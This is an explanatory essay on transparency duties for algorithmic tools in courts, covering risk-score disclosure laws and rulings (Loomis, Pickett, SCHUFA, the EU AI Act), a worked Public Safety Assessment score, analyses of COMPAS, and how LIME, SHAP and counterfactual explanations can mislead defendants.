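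The statute lets anyone inspect, audit and test the data and records that a builder used to create or validate a tool, along with the written policies on how officials use it. If the court in a criminal case has considered a tool, a party to the case may also review all the calculations and data behind their own score. Neither the tool's builder nor its user can resist discovery of this material by claiming a trade secret.

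Under this law, the 23-year-old could see how his score was calculated and which entries were used. Public access also lets a university or a public defender's office test the formula without waiting for a case.

The statute would not have helped Loomis, because it covers only pretrial tools and his judge used COMPAS at sentencing. It allows a party to review his score once the court "has considered" it, but does not require anyone to tell him that the court has done so. It also sets no penalty for a builder who refuses to cooperate, so the party would presumably have to seek a court order or ask the judge to disregard the score.

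Idaho also dropped a requirement that builders prove a tool free of bias against protected classes before courts could use it, as the legislator who wrote the bill explained in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*. The law as passed allows anyone to look for bias, but it leaves that work to people with the time and skill to do it.

### *Pickett* and the source code

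The New Jersey Appellate Division went further into the software itself in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a case about DNA evidence from a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Police who retraced Pickett's route found a revolver and a ski mask. Several of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more likely the data would be if a suspect had contributed to a sample than if an unrelated person had. The results linked Pickett to both the revolver and the mask.

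No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on its reliability. At the time, the State had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read.

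Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection on terms that the defence expert considered unworkable. He could look at the code on a computer provided to him but could not run it, and he had to take notes by hand. He would also automatically owe $1 million if he breached the agreement. Perlin himself estimated that reading the 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take a person about eight and a half years. The trial judge refused the defence's request.

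The Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that when the State uses an expert who relies on novel software of this kind, the defence may have the source code and the development records, including bug reports and change logs, if it shows a particular need for them. A judge deciding whether it has done so should consider:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
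- how specific the request is;
- how the court can safeguard the company's intellectual property;
- any other relevant factors in the case.

The court had in mind a protective order, which restricts the use of confidential material to the case and allows the judge to punish leaks. Companies regularly disclose source code under such orders in civil lawsuits. The court noted that a model order for patent cases in Northern California, some of which involve enormous sums, contains no automatic financial penalty. If a protective order is adequate when a company is sued by a commercial rival, it is hard to argue that it would be inadequate when a murder defendant asks for the code.

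New Jersey's attorney general argued that the law required general acceptance, not infallibility, and that the State had met that standard with Perlin's testimony, published validation studies and rulings from other states. Eighteen courts had already refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code, but the Appellate Division gave that number little weight. The first of those courts to admit the evidence, in Pennsylvania in 2012, had relied on two studies, and Perlin was an author of both. Later courts had cited that ruling without looking much further, and none of the courts had asked whether the code correctly carried out the method.

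Reviews of this kind had also found mistakes in other programs. A court-ordered examination of the code in a New Jersey breathalyser had revealed significant errors. In 2015, analysts found coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. In 2017, a review found that a New York City program used by prosecutors in thousands of cases was unreliable and did not work as intended. The judges accepted that these findings did not prove anything about TrueAllele, but they saw no way to find out whether it had errors without examining its code.

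Secrecy has more serious consequences here than in *Loomis*. Unless the defence can examine the code, the judge cannot properly find the software reliable, and without that finding the State cannot put the evidence before a jury. Keeping the code secret therefore disadvantages the side that wants to use the software, whereas in Wisconsin it disadvantages the defendant.

In 2023, New Jersey's Supreme Court changed the state's test for scientific evidence, deciding that judges should look at testing, error rates, standards and peer review, with general acceptance as one factor among several. Judges still cite *Pickett*, at least for its description of the technology, as the Superior Court did in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). The judge in *Caneiro* admitted STRmix evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument. The case also shows that even generous access to a program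 helps a defendant only if someone reviews it. Computer scientists testifying for the defence had insisted that a comprehensive review of the software was essential, but the judge pointed out that none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had read the supporting documentation, found it lacking and gone no further.

*Pickett* probably does not give a defendant the same right to examine a risk score. The defence in that case obtained the code to challenge expert evidence at a reliability hearing. In Wisconsin, the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, which is the reason the state's Supreme Court gave for not considering whether COMPAS would pass a reliability test.

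The argument for seeing source code is also weaker for risk scores than for DNA software. Nobody knows the true value of a DNA likelihood ratio, so reviewers have to examine how the program calculates it. A risk score can be checked, at least roughly, against what released defendants later did. When the score is a short formula, a lawyer would learn more from the weights and validation data, which Idaho makes public, than from the code.

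### The European rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless a contract, a law or the person's consent permits them. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. At first sight, neither provision seems to apply when a judge reads a score and then makes the decision herself.

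The Court of Justice of the European Union made the position less clear in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

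The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the final decision counted, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from either company. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not made the final decision.

A defendant can be in much the same position as the loan applicant in *SCHUFA* when a judge decides and a company holds the formula. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all loan applications. A defendant would need comparable evidence that judges nearly always follow the score, and a judge's independent reasons would be strong evidence that he or she had not simply followed it. *SCHUFA* might therefore apply where a judge merely signs off on a score, but probably not where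 the judge weighs it against the rest of the file.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, might be enough. The word "actually" suggests that such an explanation would also have to reflect how the system reached its result.

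The company had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court said the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a company claims a trade secret. The ruling goes further than *Loomis*, where the judges never saw the formula. It may give the customer less access than *Pickett*, because the person who examines the secret could be a judge with no training in software rather than the customer's expert.

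If a company refuses to explain, a data protection authority can order it to do so and fine it. Neither ruling holds that a court's judgment is invalid without an explanation. The GDPR applies to courts, but data protection authorities may not supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. A separate directive governs data in criminal proceedings. It also restricts purely automated decisions, but it does not list the logic involved among the things a person may ask to see. The two rulings are therefore more useful in a dispute about debt or housing than at a bail hearing.

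### The AI Act

The AI Act fits courts better because it applies whether or not a decision is fully automated. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Point 8 of Annex III includes systems used by a judicial authority or on its behalf to help it research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. This would cover a tool that drafts research memos for judges, or one that checks whether a claimant has met the legal requirements for a judgment. The Act's preamble excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from published judgments.

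Some court tools may not count as high-risk. A system is excluded if its supplier concludes that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. The supplier makes this assessment itself but must document it. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, as a risk score does. However, the Act's definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a risk score based on a short points formula might fall outside it, even if it influences a judge more than a complicated system would.

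Article 13 requires the supplier to give the "deployer", here the court, instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and explain how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions are much closer to what a judge needs than the warnings in *Loomis*, because they must include figures. But the supplier owes them to the court as an institution, so they could stay in the IT department without any judge reading them. Suppliers of high-risk court systems must also enter the instructions in a public database, where a defence lawyer could find them.

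Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system provides recommendations for a human decision. This describes a judge using a decision-support system. The supplier only has to make this awareness possible, and does not have to show that judges reject more wrong advice as a result.

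Two further provisions concern the parties. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are using such a system. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies where the deployer based the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

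Because Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", it can apply even when a judge makes the final decision, which makes it more useful to a litigant than Article 22 of the GDPR. The explanation it requires resembles the "pragmatic" explanation proposed in European legal scholarship, in which a judge says how she used the system. But Article 86 does not clearly require anyone to explain how the system produced its output, and national or EU law can make exceptions. A judge might also reply that she did not decide "on the basis of" the score, much as Loomis's judge did.

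Suppliers that break the rules on high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and to what extent to fine public bodies. The Act does not specify whether a judgment remains valid if the court failed to tell a party about the system, so that depends on national procedural law.

These provisions don't help litigants much yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The first date covers the uses listed in Annex III, including those by courts, and the second covers AI in regulated products. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably also have little effect before those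 duties apply.

### Court policies on telling the parties

Courts also make rules for their own judges, and can do so faster than legislatures. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* guidance of October 2025 applies to judges, clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. It holds judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It does not require them to tell the parties that they used AI, on the grounds that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

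Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice, similarly said in a speech that AI is "just a tool" like many others that lawyers use, but that it can be "super-dangerous" in the wrong hands. EIN, an immigration law network, quoted the speech.

The argument against requiring judges to disclose their use of AI has some merit, but it is much stronger for a research summary than for a risk score, which is evidence about one of the parties. A judge does not announce which textbook she read first or what her assistant said about the case. If she checks every authority in an AI-written summary and rejects half of it, a notice that she "used AI" might mislead the parties more than it informs them. But an assistant's mistakes affect the cases he works on, while a fault in a common tool can affect cases in every court that uses it. Litigants who do not know about the tool cannot compare their experiences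 of it.

The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. It prohibits judges from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments, and limits them to approved tools for other work. Courts must record each use, including the tool and how a person verified the output. Anyone who breaks the rules may face disciplinary action. The record would be valuable evidence in an appeal, but the policy does not require the judge to send it to the parties or tell them it exists.

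In December 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published nonbinding guidelines recommending that courts use AI transparently and be able to explain it. A litigant could cite them to persuade a judge to disclose her use of AI, but could not appeal on the ground that she ignored them.

### Who receives the information

Sorting the binding duties by who receives the information shows how much depends on a party asking for it.

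| Who is informed | Duty | Stage | If it is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Written warnings about COMPAS in Wisconsin, which the defendant also sees | Before sentencing | The sentence can stand if the judge would have imposed it anyway |
| Judge, through the court | Supplier's instructions and oversight features under Articles 13 and 14 | Before the court starts using the system | Fines for the supplier |
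| Parties | Calculations and data behind a pretrial score in Idaho | On request, once the court has considered the score | No penalty set; a party can seek a court order |
| Parties | Source code and development records under *Pickett* | On request, during the reliability hearing | The judge cannot properly find the software reliable |
| Parties | Explanation of an automated decision under the GDPR | On request | An order or fine, except where a court acts judicially |
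| Parties | Notice under Article 26 | When the court uses the system on their case | National law decides |
| Parties | Explanation under Article 86 | On request, after the decision | National law decides |
| Regulator only | The supplier's technical documentation and, if necessary, source code under the AI Act | On request | Fines for the supplier |
| Court administration only | Kerala's record of AI use | At each use | Disciplinary action |

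Article 26 is the only duty to parties that clearly applies without a request, and courts will not have to follow it until December 2027. The other rights are of little use without notice that a tool is being used. Idaho's public records are a partial exception, because anyone can read about a tool before it is used in a particular case.

EU regulators will have the most access to information. They can demand the supplier's documentation and, if testing and audits are not enough, its source code. But they must keep trade secrets confidential and may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. A regulator that finds a serious fault in a risk tool can order the supplier to correct it, but cannot reopen cases that judges have already decided using the tool.

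## Risk scores that can be calculated by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is free for courts to use and, unlike some risk scores, has a public formula. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the whole formula in four pages and is published by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the group that trains courts to use the PSA. A defence lawyer can check any PSA score by hand in a few minutes.

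The PSA gives three results. Two are scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest before the case ends. The third is a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Older documents call the second score "new criminal activity", which is a little misleading because the score counts arrests whether or not they lead to a conviction.

### One defendant's score

Seven of the nine factors count towards the new-arrest score. In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 26-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a pending charge, a conviction for a misdemeanor (a less serious crime), a 30-day jail sentence on his record and a court date he missed last year.

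| Factor | Entry | Points | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier jail or prison sentence | Yes, corrected to no | 2 | 0 |
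| **Total** | | **7** | **5** |
| **Score from 1 to 6** | | **5** | **4** |

The last line comes from a second official table, which converts points to a score: 0 points gives a score of 1; 1–2 points, a score of 2; 3–4 points, a score of 3; 5–6 points, a score of 4; 7–8 points, a score of 5; and 9–13 points, a score of 6. The maximum is 13 points.

The score is corrected because his lawyer finds that the judge suspended the 30-day sentence. Under New Mexico Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Definitions* (2023), a sentence counts only if it is a single sentence of 14 days or more and was not suspended. Removing the two points for that sentence lowers the score from 5 to 4.

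The lawyer can also see which objections are worth making. This man had 7 points, so removing even one would have lowered his new-arrest score to 4. If he had had 8, removing one would not have changed the score. If the mistake had been counting the missed court date when he was in custody elsewhere, New Mexico's rules would have removed it from both scores, lowering his new-arrest score to 4 and his court-date score from 4 to 3.

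Although the Public Safety Assessment can be scored by hand, its core requirements, in *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), prohibit court staff from doing so because people make mistakes. Staff must use software, and every report must show the person's result on all nine factors, which allows the lawyer to repeat the sum. All of this helps the defendant contest the score, but only experiments can show whether it also helps judges reject wrong scores.

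Even when a formula is public, people can disagree about whether a score was calculated correctly. In July 2017 a San Francisco judge followed the PSA-based recommendation and released a 19-year-old with a previous conviction. Five days later, police say, he took part in a robbery in which a 71-year-old man died. The head of the non-profit that ran the tool said her staff had apparently miscounted his earlier days in jail, according to WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017). TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* reports that prosecutors said the correct entry would have produced a recommendation to hold him. But according to *Bail or Jail?*, a sheriff's spokeswoman later told KQED that the calculation had been correct and that officials had run it several times to make sure. Outsiders can look up how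 many points a jail sentence adds, but they cannot tell who was right without the man's record.

A score depends on how the factors are defined as well as on how many points they add. A pending charge adds 3 points, more than any other factor. New Mexico counts it only if it was pending when the new offence allegedly took place, while the *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, counts it if it was pending at the time of arrest. If the shoplifting came before the other charge and the arrest came after it, the man's corrected record would give him 5 points and a score of 4 under the manual, but 2 points and a score of 2 under New Mexico's definition.

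### What the formula leaves open

The published table lists 2 points for a jail sentence but doesn't include the reason. According to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the developers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dating from 2001 to 2011, and used about half of them. They tested hundreds of possible factors and found that facts available only from interviews did not improve the predictions. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, and based the points on the rounded multipliers. The PSA simplifies the regression because it adds points instead of multiplying odds.

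The formula also does not show how often people with a given score are arrested again. In the data behind the PSA, 48% of people with a new-arrest score of 5 had a new arrest, compared with 30% of those with a 4. That is a large difference for the shoplifter, but the figures cover only released defendants, and they come from other places and from roughly 15 or more years ago. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research therefore advises each court to check the tool against local outcomes before using it, or within a year of starting to use it, and to repeat the check every few years. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports such a check for one county.

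Checking a risk score locally can reveal faults that nobody could find by reading its formula. In *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, Skog and Lacoe (2021) rated the scores as fair to good predictors, but found that the same new-arrest score meant different risks for men and women, and the same court-date score meant different risks for people of different races.

Deciding what a court should do with a score of 5 is a policy choice that can't be made from data. Skog and Lacoe give the example of one place that recommends against releasing anyone whose chance of arrest is above 45%, and another that recommends intensive supervision for people between 45% and 50%. If both used the 48% figure, the shoplifter's uncorrected score would lead the first to recommend jail and the second to recommend supervised release.

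Local tables may also contain rules that don't depend on the score. San Francisco's table listed 12 groups of offences, and later 7 more, that automatically led to a recommendation against release. Other charges raised the recommended supervision by one level. These rules changed the recommendation for 26% of the people whom the court released and 33% of those it detained throughout. In those cases, a lawyer who checked only the PSA sum would have missed the rule that changed the recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research now says that such a table should never include detention, but San Francisco was still using its older table in 2021.

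### What outsiders could learn about COMPAS

The general design of COMPAS is public too. Northpointe, its supplier, collects 137 items with a questionnaire, combines some of them into subscales such as "history of violence", and adds those to two terms for age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the supplier's formula for the risk of violence, which has this form:

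violence score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × problems with work and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

The supplier does not disclose the weights *w* or how it converts answers into subscales. A defendant can see that a history of violence raises his score, but cannot tell whether correcting one entry would lower it from 8 to 7.

Rudin and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They had data for 15 of the 18 items on crime, violence and noncompliance, but for none of the 22 on work, education and substance abuse.

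They had some success with age. At any given age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no record before the current arrest. If Northpointe's documented formula were accurate, these lowest scores would fall in a straight line as age rises. But for the general risk of reoffending, each additional year lowered the raw score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, and by only 0.021 after about 50. The formula still looked like a sum, but apparently not the one in the documentation, and no earlier study had identified the discrepancy.

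Rudin and colleagues had much less success with the rest. Once they had subtracted the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Manchanda and colleagues that COMPAS depends largely on age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues could not tell whether the unexplained part came from the missing questionnaire items or from mistakes in the data or the scoring. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violence score. That could be a typing error or what the formula is supposed to produce.

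The secrecy also weakened a well-known criticism of COMPAS. Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica had built a statistical model of the scores and concluded that being black raised a person's score even after accounting for criminal history. Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis and got the same result, but they think the result came from dividing people into three broad age groups. When they used their own age curve, adding race to their most accurate model reduced its typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They therefore suspect that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, but only the supplier can confirm this.

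### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already argued that nobody should use a black box for decisions like these if a readable model would do. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either too complicated to follow or secret. She thinks that COMPAS is secret but not too complicated, and that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

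Her first argument concerns the use of a second, simpler model to explain the black box. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, the court could use it instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and a defendant cannot tell whether his is one of them.

This argument does not hold for explanations of a single output, because a statement such as "With one fewer missed court date, the category would have been medium" can be exactly true of a model that nobody could follow. Rudin answers that such a statement still does not help a judge combine the score with facts outside the database.

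That answer is convincing for courts because a judge who reads the PSA table can see that the new-arrest score doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. She can then weigh the charge herself without counting it twice. COMPAS doesn't seem to include it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin also points out that long questionnaires are more likely to contain mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all questionnaires with over 130 entries will contain an error. Most of those errors would not affect the two COMPAS reoffending scores, because each uses only 26 of the items and two ages. At that error rate, about a quarter of those scores would use at least one wrong entry, compared with about 7% of PSA new-arrest scores. But a single mistake can matter more in a short formula, as the shoplifter's jail sentence shows.

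### Do short formulas predict as well?

A readable formula would be a poor bargain if it led judges to jail many more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Much of the early evidence that it need not do so came from Broward County. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
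- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for anyone who matches none of its rules for predicting arrest. On the Broward data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. It also uses sex openly, so a defendant could challenge that rule directly, whereas neither side in *Loomis* could establish how COMPAS used sex.

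A person might have written these rules on the back of an envelope, but a program called CORELS found them by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, likewise found that a simple formula with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS.

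Software can also choose the points in a points system. Rudin gives an example with five items, four of which add a point, while being 40 or older subtracts one. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest within three years by about 2.7. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. A short table gives the risk for every total, whereas the PSA's official tables give only a score from 1 to 6. Rudin says that the older method of rounding the results of a regression tends to be less accurate. The PSA's developers used roughly that method.

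Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, made a broader comparison with data from Broward County and Kentucky. Their 12 tasks were to predict six kinds of reoffending, each over six months and over two years. Complex models did not do significantly better than readable ones on any task, and the readable models generally did better than COMPAS and the PSA. Models also tended to be less accurate when the researchers applied them to data from the other place, so the PSA may be less accurate because it uses the same formula everywhere.

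Rudin wrote or co-wrote much of this work, but Dressel and Farid provide a useful independent check. Arnold Ventures, which supports the PSA, paid for part of the 2020 study, though the results were not favorable to the PSA.

In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still described the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods as mixed. One review they cite found that tools used in sentencing scored between 0.57 and 0.75 on the area under the curve (0.5 is guessing) in studies with more than 500 people. Those scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but more complex models have not reliably done better. The complex New York bail model of Kleinberg and colleagues did very well in simulations, but these compared it with judges, so they don't show that a short formula would have done worse.

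### Text and long lists of variables

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that complex models offer little advantage in criminal risk assessment because the data usually contain only a few variables, such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. The PSA's developers started with hundreds of factors and kept nine. Complex models have a clearer advantage with text, sound and video, where the useful patterns involve many inputs at once.

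This reply works for the data courts have now, but those data are limited partly because nobody enters the rest. In Harris County, for instance, the severity of an assault appeared in the paperwork but not in the database. A language model could read that paperwork, while a points formula could use severity only if the court added a field for it and someone filled it in.

Adding the field may still be the better option. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records that included free text. On the same data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved more when the team could interpret a model's results, find problems in the data and reprocess it.

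She proposes banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require suppliers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule may be more practical for a tool that reads police reports. The court could then see how many mistakes it would avoid by accepting a score that the shoplifter's lawyer could no longer recalculate.

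## Explanations computed after the output, and why they can mislead

If a court accepts a score that no lawyer can recalculate, the supplier can still offer a post-hoc explanation. Many programs that produce these explanations give the model altered versions of the case and record how the output changes.

A hypothetical model with two inputs can show how three common explanation methods work and why their results differ. It estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest from whether he is under 25 and whether he has a prior conviction.

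| | No prior conviction | Prior conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or older | 20% | 20% |
| Under 25 | 20% | 50% |

The defendant is 22, and his record shows a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. Neither his age nor the conviction makes a difference on its own, but together they raise his risk score by 30 percentage points, to 50%. The court labels anyone at 30% or above "high risk".

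Anyone who can see the table needs no further explanation. The methods are meant for models with dozens or hundreds of inputs, which are too many to show in a table.

### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to replace a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to be accurate near one case. The software takes four steps:

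1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by removing some of the inputs.
2. It runs the real model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a short weighted sum to the results and reports the inputs that count most in that sum.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* with the lowest value of

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

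where *f* is the real model, *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the copies, *π* sets the weight of each copy, and *Ω* is a penalty for long formulas.

The example has only four possible people, so a simplified LIME could run the model on all of them. The number of points it gives the conviction depends on how it weights those people, even though the model stays the same. If it weights them equally, the conviction gets 15 points. If a person who differs from the defendant in one fact counts half, and a person who differs in both counts a quarter, it gets 20. If the person who differs in both doesn't count at all, it gets 30.

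No weighted sum can reproduce the table, because the effect of a conviction depends on age. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves in a complicated way even for cases similar to the one being explained, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

### SHAP

SHAP (short for "Shapley additive explanations") leaves less to choose. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from a method in game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, such as an average defendant, and adds the real defendant's facts one at a time. Each fact gets credit for the change in the output when it is added. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages the credit over every possible order:

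*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *φᵢ* is the number of points assigned to input *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. *S* is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and the sum Σ runs over all such sets. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the defendant's values and the others have baseline values. *S* ∪ {*i*} is *S* with *i* added. An exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1), and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

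The baseline is an older person without convictions, whose risk is 20%. If the software adds the conviction first, the risk stays at 20%, and adding the defendant's age then raises it to 50%. In the other order, age adds nothing and the conviction adds 30 points. Averaged over both orders, each fact adds 15 points, which brings the baseline of 20% up to the defendant's 50%.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output by adding up points for each input, only SHAP has three properties at once. The points add up to the model's output, an absent input gets none, and an input never loses points when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is an advantage over LIME, whose weights the user has to choose, but the three properties don't determine which baseline to use.

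### Counterfactual explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual. In their example, a lender tells a loan applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000 a year and would have accepted her at £45,000. Formally, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

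The applicant learns how the decision depends on facts about her, but nothing about how the model calculated it. Wachter and colleagues see this as a strength, since few people could understand the internal state of a model with millions of variables.

For the 22-year-old, a correct counterfactual is "Without the conviction, your risk would have been 20%." Another is "If you had been 25 or older, your risk would have been 20%." Each changes one fact, so neither is obviously the smaller change. If he receives only the second, the explanation is true but of no use to him.

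### Fifteen points or thirty?

Suppose the defendant reads in the SHAP result that his conviction contributed 15 points. He might reasonably conclude that removing it would lower his risk to 35%. That would still make him "high risk", so he might not contest the entry. In fact, without the conviction, the model would put his risk at 20%, and he would no longer be labelled "high risk".

Both numbers are correct. The 15 points are the conviction's share of the rise from 20% to 50%, while the 30 points are the effect of removing it and leaving his age alone. Removing his youth would also lower the risk by 30 points, but SHAP can't assign 30 points to each input because its values must add up to the total rise of 30. A defendant with a wrong entry needs to know the effect of removing it, which the counterfactual gives but SHAP doesn't.

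Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The last aim makes sense for a loan applicant, who may be able to earn more, but much less sense for a defendant, who can't undo a conviction or change their age before the hearing. In court, counterfactuals are mainly useful for contesting incorrect entries.

### The choice of baseline

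The 15 points also depend on comparing the defendant with an older person without convictions. Other baselines give different results for the same man and the same model:

| Baseline | Points for the conviction | Points for age |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or older, no conviction | 15 | 15 |
| 25 or older, with a conviction | 0 | 30 |
| Under 25, no conviction | 30 | 0 |

SHAP software often uses a group of real people as the reference and averages over them, so the explanation depends on who is in the group. If they are mostly older people with convictions, the disputed conviction will hardly seem to matter.

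The right baseline is hard to determine. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of personal data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. For age, a baseline of zero would compare the defendant with a newborn. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice as unimportant as long as the reference data resemble the model's training data. On that view, the main danger is a skewed reference group. A court would still have to find out who is in that group, and its tool may have been trained on people from elsewhere. Loomis's expert raised much the same problem about COMPAS.

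### Correlated inputs

SHAP has to fill in the facts it has not yet added, which is difficult when facts tend to occur together. Suppose a different model gives 50% to anyone with a conviction and 20% to everyone else, and ignores addresses. Half of all defendants live in the north of the city, where 60% have a conviction, and half live in the south, where 20% do. The average score is 32%. A man from the north with a conviction scores 50%, so SHAP has to explain a difference of 18 points.

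If the software fills in missing facts by drawing them at random from all defendants, his conviction gets 18 points and his address gets none. If it draws them only from people who share the facts already added, his conviction gets 15 points and his address gets 3. The model never uses the address, but the address gets points because people in the north are more likely to have convictions.

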